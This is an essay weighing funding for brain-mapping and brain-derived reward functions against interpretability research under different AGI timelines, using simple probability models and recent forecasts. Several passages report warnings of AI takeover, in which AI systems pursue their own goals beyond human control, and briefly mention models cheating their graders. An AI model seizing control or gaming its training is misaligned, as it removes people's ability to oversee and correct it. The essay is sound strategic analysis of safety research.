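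E11 Bio is harder to judge. It published its methods months later than Payne had promised. One late paper is weak evidence about a five-year plan, but IFP's schedule has no room for such delays. If E11 Bio is keeping to its plan of tenfold growth a year, the volume and number of barcodes should now be about a hundred times what they were in 2024. A funder should ask for those figures before paying for a second organisation to use the same technology.

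### New projects in 2026

Stanford's Digital Brain Project, launched on 2 November, is much closer to the Human Brain Project in ambition. Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford declined to tell The Transmitter how much. The team plans to scan the brains of roughly 100 people for about 140 hours each over five years and train an AI model to predict brain activity. Nine days after the launch, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

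Some brain scanners locate activity to within about a millimetre but are slow, while others track it by the millisecond but locate it poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model required to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will have a higher resolution than either, rivalling that of recordings from inside the skull. The institute rightly calls this a hypothesis. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, and although human neurons are less densely packed, an enormous number of different circuits could produce the same scan.

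Meta, Neuralink and others have also released or started building large models of brain activity this year, and several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Some neuroscientists doubt that such a model would explain much even if it predicted well. In November, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton published a debate about whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether understanding a brain requires modelling the body too.

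People often call this kind of model a "digital twin", which is also misleading. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the AI researcher Ruohan Zhang argues that a true twin represents one particular person and stays connected to that person's brain through data, so a general model trained on 100 people wouldn't qualify.

Stanford's project could still help patients, which is its main purpose, but it is a poor source of reward functions. Its first experiments are about watching, listening, remembering and describing scenes, and the human hypothalamus would fill only about 4,000 of the scanner's cubic-millimetre units.

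The NSF's new imaging centre is more modest and probably more useful for this purpose. The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* describes a five-year project to give scientists across the country access to electron microscopy that only a handful of laboratories have now. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the FlyWire map, leads the project. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock would rather help other researchers make small maps that they can compare than pursue another "Mount Everest" connectome.

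The NSF has funded brain mapping this year, but for many small samples instead of five whole brains. That might suit a safety funder well, since comparing the same few cell groups in mice and voles is a small project of this kind. But the centre may not have enough capacity. At the hippocampus project's rate, its entire budget would map only 6–9 cubic millimetres, less than one mouse hypothalamus, and researchers who study sharks' eyes and brain parasites will want to use it too. The team also has to design and build the centre first.

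### What better organisation can't shorten

Good organisation speeds up work that people already know how to do. Engineers can turn an unreliable method into a routine one, and managers can keep the team cutting the tissue busy while the imaging team waits for a part. With enough money, an organisation can run a hundred microscopes at once. A focused research organisation (FRO) would probably do all this better than a group of professors with other commitments.

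A focused research organisation (FRO) could also speed up some of the follow-up experiments. Many of the same steps are needed to find out what each of a hundred groups of hypothalamic cells does, and one organisation could use the same mouse lines and behavioural tests for all of them. This may be a better use of an FRO than the map, because medical funders are less likely to pay for these experiments.

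A focused organisation still has to wait for animals to breed, and for one experiment to suggest the next. Its managers can enforce a deadline for imaging 10 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, but they can't set a useful one for working out why voles care about their mates. Carboncopies argues that the main difficulty in brain emulation has already moved from collecting data to building and testing models with it. If so, an organisation that only collects data will add to the data waiting to be interpreted.

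IFP's five years therefore cover only the first part of the work. Congress has already drafted its budget for 2027, so federal money would probably arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, though a philanthropist could start sooner. The table adds five years to study a hundred well-chosen cell groups and two years to turn the results into a reward function and test it. Both figures are rather optimistic guesses.

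| Step completed | FRO on schedule | FRO takes twice as long | No FRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mouse map | October 2029 | October 2031 | 2037 |
| Reward circuits labelled | October 2030 | October 2033 | 2038 |
| Hundred cell groups studied | October 2035 | October 2038 | 2043 |
| Reward function tested | October 2037 | October 2040 | 2045 |

The last column shows a scenario in which the NIH's ten-year mapping programme leads to a mouse connectome in 2037 and someone then pays for the same follow-up.

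Halstead gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, three months after the first mouse map in the fastest schedule, and an 80% chance by January 2035, before the follow-up experiments end. If AGI comes soon after that, even a perfectly run focused research organization (FRO) would be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. In that case, all three schedules would finish at least five years before AGI, and an FRO would not have been needed to finish in time.

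On these dates, the FRO matters only if AGI arrives between about 2037 and 2045, or between 2040 and 2045 if the maps take twice as long as planned. A funder who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in the longer period, and a 20% chance that the finished research is useful, would estimate about a 4% chance that the FRO matters.

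## Why short and long timelines lead to opposite conclusions

Two funders can agree about everything to do with mice, microscopes and money, and still rank the same two grants in opposite order because they expect AGI at different times. A simple model shows how this happens. The value of a project is

*s* × P(*T* > *t*) × *B*,

where *s* is the chance that the project succeeds, *t* is the number of years until the result is ready and AI developers have adopted it, *T* is the number of years until AGI, and *B* is the benefit of a success that comes in time.

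Two imaginary projects cost the same and would do the same amount of good, so only the first two factors matter. One is a brain project that needs 12 years and has a 30% chance of success, and the other is an interpretability project that needs 2 years and has a 5% chance. These numbers are illustrative, although 12 years is about right for a brain-inspired reward function, which wouldn't be ready before late 2037 even on an optimistic schedule.

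| Funder | Chance AGI takes over 12 years | Chance AGI takes over 2 years | Brain project | Interpretability project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 10% | 90% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Long timelines | 60% | 98% | 18% | 4.9% |

The interpretability project scores about the same with both funders. The brain project is worth six times as much to the second funder as to the first, which reverses the ranking. AE Studio reasoned like the first funder when it moved away from brain-computer interfaces.

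### Why the median can mislead

In this example, the brain project wins whenever

P(*T* > 12) ÷ P(*T* > 2) > 5% ÷ 30%, or one in six.

The left side is the chance that AGI takes more than 12 years, given that it takes more than two. It is 11% for the first funder and 61% for the second.

The median date isn't part of this condition, so a funder with a surprisingly early median can still prefer the brain project. The table shows the earliest median at which the brain project is the better choice, for different guesses about the project's chance of success. It assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year.

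| Chance the brain project succeeds | Median AGI date must be at least |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4 years away |
| 15% | 6 years away |
| 10% | 10 years away |
| 6% | 38 years away |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the 30% figure. A more realistic funder might give the project an even chance of producing a clear answer and a one in five chance that the answer is useful, for a combined chance of 10%. At 10%, the old rule of thumb that brain research is for people who expect AGI to take a decade or more is about right.

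Byrnes gives another reason to keep the figure low. He worries that human social instincts may have good effects only if an agent lives at human speed among people of comparable power for as long as it runs, not just while it grows up.

### The dates people now give

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and anyone who tried to stop them would do as badly as a private citizen taking on the US military.

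A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so he presumably thinks AGI is at least as likely by then.

Halstead, who in August gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, now expects much faster progress too. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that an AI company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive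 before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

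This is important evidence, but it concerns one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The group's extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. It published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

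The group's forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made only slight changes, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, still gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now the whole group expects it in 2027. Nobody can start and stop a 12-year research programme after each update.

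The panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute still has much longer timelines, with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. The share of its experts who think AI is most likely to be the "technology of the century" has grown from 38% to 53%. But about three-quarters of participants have changed their rating of AI's eventual importance by no more than one point on the scale since the first survey.

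Todd's scoring of recent forecasts counts against such a late date. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but treating their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

Some recent evidence also supports longer timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes rapidly growing AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough, but also reports that AI still struggles to run a business and that letting models compute for longer before answering produced smaller gains than people had believed.

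Someone as worried as Christiano need not dismiss the brain project. The case for dismissing it would be strong if his one-in-three chance applied anew each year. The chance of AGI taking more than 12 years would then be below 1%, and the brain project would score 0.2%, compared with 2.2% for the interpretability project.

But the chance probably isn't the same every year. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, perhaps something turned out to be harder than it looked, or governments stepped in. Either would make a long delay more likely. Suppose, then, that AGI has a 45% chance of taking more than two years and a 10% chance of taking more than 12. The brain project scores 3% and the interpretability project only 2.25%, because very short timelines hurt both of them. With a 10% chance of success, though, the brain project scores 1% and loses again. (Christiano hasn't published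 a figure for 12 years, so the 10% is a guess.)

### Expecting a different kind of AGI

Byrnes has loosely guessed that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could come sooner or later, so he doesn't fit neatly into the short-timelines or long-timelines camp. He and Christiano disagree mostly about what AGI will be, and the expected date follows from that.

Byrnes guesses that the kind of training used for language models will keep producing more impressive tools but won't lead to machines that could run the world without us. He used to say that language models would "plateau", but in June he said he regretted the word, pointing out that chess programs keep getting better at chess and still aren't going to take over the world. He expects language models to keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter, and he thinks people will invent whatever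 comes next with only modest help from AI.

This makes brain research look better to Byrnes. The research has more time to finish, and its results are more likely to help, because a brain-like AGI could use a reward function copied from the brain. He therefore wants slow work such as connectomics to begin now. He points out that researchers may need years to make sense of a wiring map and might then want to make a better one.

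The model can include this if it treats the two kinds of AGI separately. The figures are again invented.

| | Language models become AGI | AGI is brain-like |
|---|---|---|
| AGI takes over 12 years | 5% | 60% |
| AGI takes over 2 years | 85% | 100% |
| Brain project succeeds | 5% | 30% |
| Interpretability project succeeds | 5% | 1% |
| Brain project's score | 0.25% | 18% |
| Interpretability project's score | 4.25% | 1% |

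The 60% roughly matches Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, about 65% of which lies beyond year 12. The interpretability project does badly in the last column because it studies language models, and its findings might not transfer.

With these numbers, the brain project scores higher if the chance of brain-like AGI is above 19%. A funder who gives Byrnes's prediction a 20% chance of being right would be almost indifferent, since the brain project scores 3.8% and the alternative 3.6%. At 80%, the brain project scores 14.5% and the alternative 1.7%.

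The brain project is more likely to be useful if AGI takes longer, so a funder who gives Byrnes a one in five chance of being right could easily underestimate its value by averaging the chances separately and then multiplying them. The average chance that AGI takes more than 12 years is 16%, and the project's average chance of success is 10%. Their product is 1.6%, less than half the correct answer.

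The 60% is open to challenge. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, the important question is how new. The essay pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree, where today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with each other and a distant one with everything else descended from the neural networks of the 1960s. AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it may branch off quite late.

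The essay's landmarks include modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. The gaps of seven, five and two years suggest that another landmark could arrive well within 12 years. If brain-like AGI has only a 20% chance of taking more than 12 years, a funder would need to think brain-like AGI 44% likely, instead of 19%, to prefer the brain project. A system built by adding a small new idea to language models also might have no place for rules from the hypothalamus.

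*my research agenda and work* takes this middle position. It predicts that developers will most likely reach AI capable of taking over by adding continuous learning and something like executive function to language models, and it tries to identify the alignment problems those additions would cause. It also acknowledges that Byrnes's scenario could produce such AI first. So even people who agree with Byrnes that today's language models lack something important can have good reasons to spend their next dollar on alignment work for language models.

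### Spreading money across dates

Suppose a third funder thinks the first two are equally likely to be right. Averaging their probabilities gives a 35% chance that AGI takes more than 12 years and a 94% chance that it takes more than two. The brain project then scores 10.5% and the interpretability project 4.7%.

The brain project is easily the better choice because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Choosing the brain project loses 1.5 percentage points if the short-timeline funder is right, while choosing interpretability loses 13.1 if the long-timeline funder is right. A 10% chance that the long-timeline funder is right is therefore enough to favour the brain project. But this argument for hedging against long timelines depends heavily on the brain project's chance of success. If that chance is only 10%, the long-timeline funder has to be 76% likely to be right.

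This calculation still puts all the money into one project. The best opportunities in each field run out, which is a better reason to spread the money than the risk of losing it all. People spread their savings because losing everything would be terrible for them, but that reason doesn't apply to a philanthropist trying to do as much good as possible on average.

Byrnes makes a version of this argument for researchers. He argues that different people should prepare for different forms of AGI because nobody knows which form it will take, and he considers the brain-like scenario by far the more under-resourced. The Astera Institute has funded his work since 2022. On this view, the important thing is how the whole field divides its effort, so a single funder doesn't have to divide its own funding the same way.

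If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, and the scores measure the good done by raising each budget by a given percentage, the ideal division is proportional to the scores. The short-timeline funder would then give 40% of the combined budget to brain research, and the long-timeline funder would give 79%. The actual share is probably around 1%, so on this reasoning the next dollar should go to brain research whichever funder is right.

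The formula doesn't suit brain maps, so that conclusion is too strong for them, but it does support cheap work such as testing invented social drives in simulated agents. A funder with short timelines could pay for such tests without believing that anyone will finish mapping a vole's brain.

### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when a year of work does the most good if the danger is still some way off. One consideration, which he called nearsightedness, favours waiting, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help.

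For example, a funder in 2014 who wanted to make the reward functions of future AI safer couldn't have known about the transformer, which was introduced three years later. Much of the work on game-playing agents from that period doesn't apply directly to chatbots.

Ord's other considerations favour starting early. Setting a field's direction is easier before people have committed to one. Researchers who improve their skills or recruit others early benefit for longer. Some problems also have serial depth, meaning they need many steps, each building on the one before. Ord concluded that the following decade should emphasise direction, skills and growth, with more research on specific dangers afterwards.

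That decade ended in 2024, so a funder with short timelines who accepts the argument should now mostly pay for direct work on the AI systems companies are building. Training a neuroscientist for five years to study reward circuits makes sense only if AGI is well over five years away.

For a funder with long timelines, the case for brain research is more mixed. The research involves many steps that must be done in order, so an early start helps. But designing a reward function for a machine that nobody has invented yet is also the sort of task that suffers most from our inability to foresee what will be needed. Additional money is better spent on the parts of the research that would apply to many kinds of machine, such as finding out how fixed rules can train a flexible learner to care about anything at all.

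### Where a dollar has more leverage

People who expect AGI soon sometimes add that a dollar does more good in short-timeline futures because less other money will be spent on the problem. Suppose AI safety gets a steady $1.5 billion a year, which is a guess. If AGI comes in two years, the field will have spent $3 billion by then, compared with $18 billion if it comes in 12. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar spent now does six times as much good in the first case. If safety budgets keep growing, the difference is even larger.

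This is a good argument for giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies. It works best for research that later funders could support just as well, and less well for slow research, because extra money in 2035 can't make up for the years lost by not starting in 2027. A funder who wants to help in long-timeline futures should leave quick work to later donors, who will have better information, and fund now the slow work that those donors couldn't speed up.

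Long timelines also make slow work less urgent, though. If somebody else would start the brain project five years later anyway, starting now matters only if AGI arrives between 12 and 17 years from now. Suppose the long-timeline funder gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives in that five-year period is then about 11%, and the brain project's score falls from 18% to 3.3%. That is below the interpretability project's 4.9%, unless somebody else would soon do that project too. So the long-timeline funder's case for brain research depends on others continuing to neglect it.

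On the shortest timelines, the problem is the opposite, because very few projects can finish in time. A two-year interpretability project is useless if superintelligence arrives in one year. Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the period of rapid improvement. Anyone who finds that frightening has a reason to put additional funding toward gaining more time.

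### What a pause would change

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks fixing security would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12, and that he admits his view isn't widely held. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. For people with timelines this short, the best use of money may be neither the brain project nor the interpretability project.

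In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, the LessWrong user Oscar reports that forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that government rules or voluntary restraint would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that is better than top experts. When Oscar combined their forecast with the one from Lifland's group, the median date moved seven to nine months later.

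Delaying AGI by a year hardly helps research that takes a long time. A 12-year project would then finish in time if AGI would otherwise have taken more than 11 years. For the short-timeline funder, this might raise the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 12%, and the brain project's score from 3% to 3.6%, which is still below the interpretability project's score.

A ten-year pause starting now would reverse the short-timeline funder's answer. The brain project would be in time if AGI needed more than two years of further development, which this funder thinks is 90% likely. Its score would rise to 27%, while the interpretability project's could rise to at most 5%. Even a 6.4% chance of such a pause would put the brain project ahead. The Swift Centre's 19% can't be used as the probability of this pause, because the longest delay category in its forecast was two years or more, and ten years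 is far longer.

Funders who wait to see whether a pause happens before funding slow research may get the results too late. A 12-year project that starts on the first day of a ten-year pause finishes two years after the pause ends, and one that starts five years into the pause finishes seven years after. Shortening the project by a year helps it as much as lengthening the pause by a year, so a funder can compare the cost of each. A longer pause also helps every other kind of safety research, and emulation needs one even more than wiring maps do. But a strict pause might hold back some of the AI that would speed up neuroscience.

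Oscar's calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AGI is near or far, but governments are probably more likely to act when the danger looks close. If so, a funder with short timelines should expect pauses mainly in futures where the brain project would otherwise have no chance of finishing. Long pauses would then be more valuable to the project than an average across all futures would suggest, but a pause helps only if someone has already started the work.
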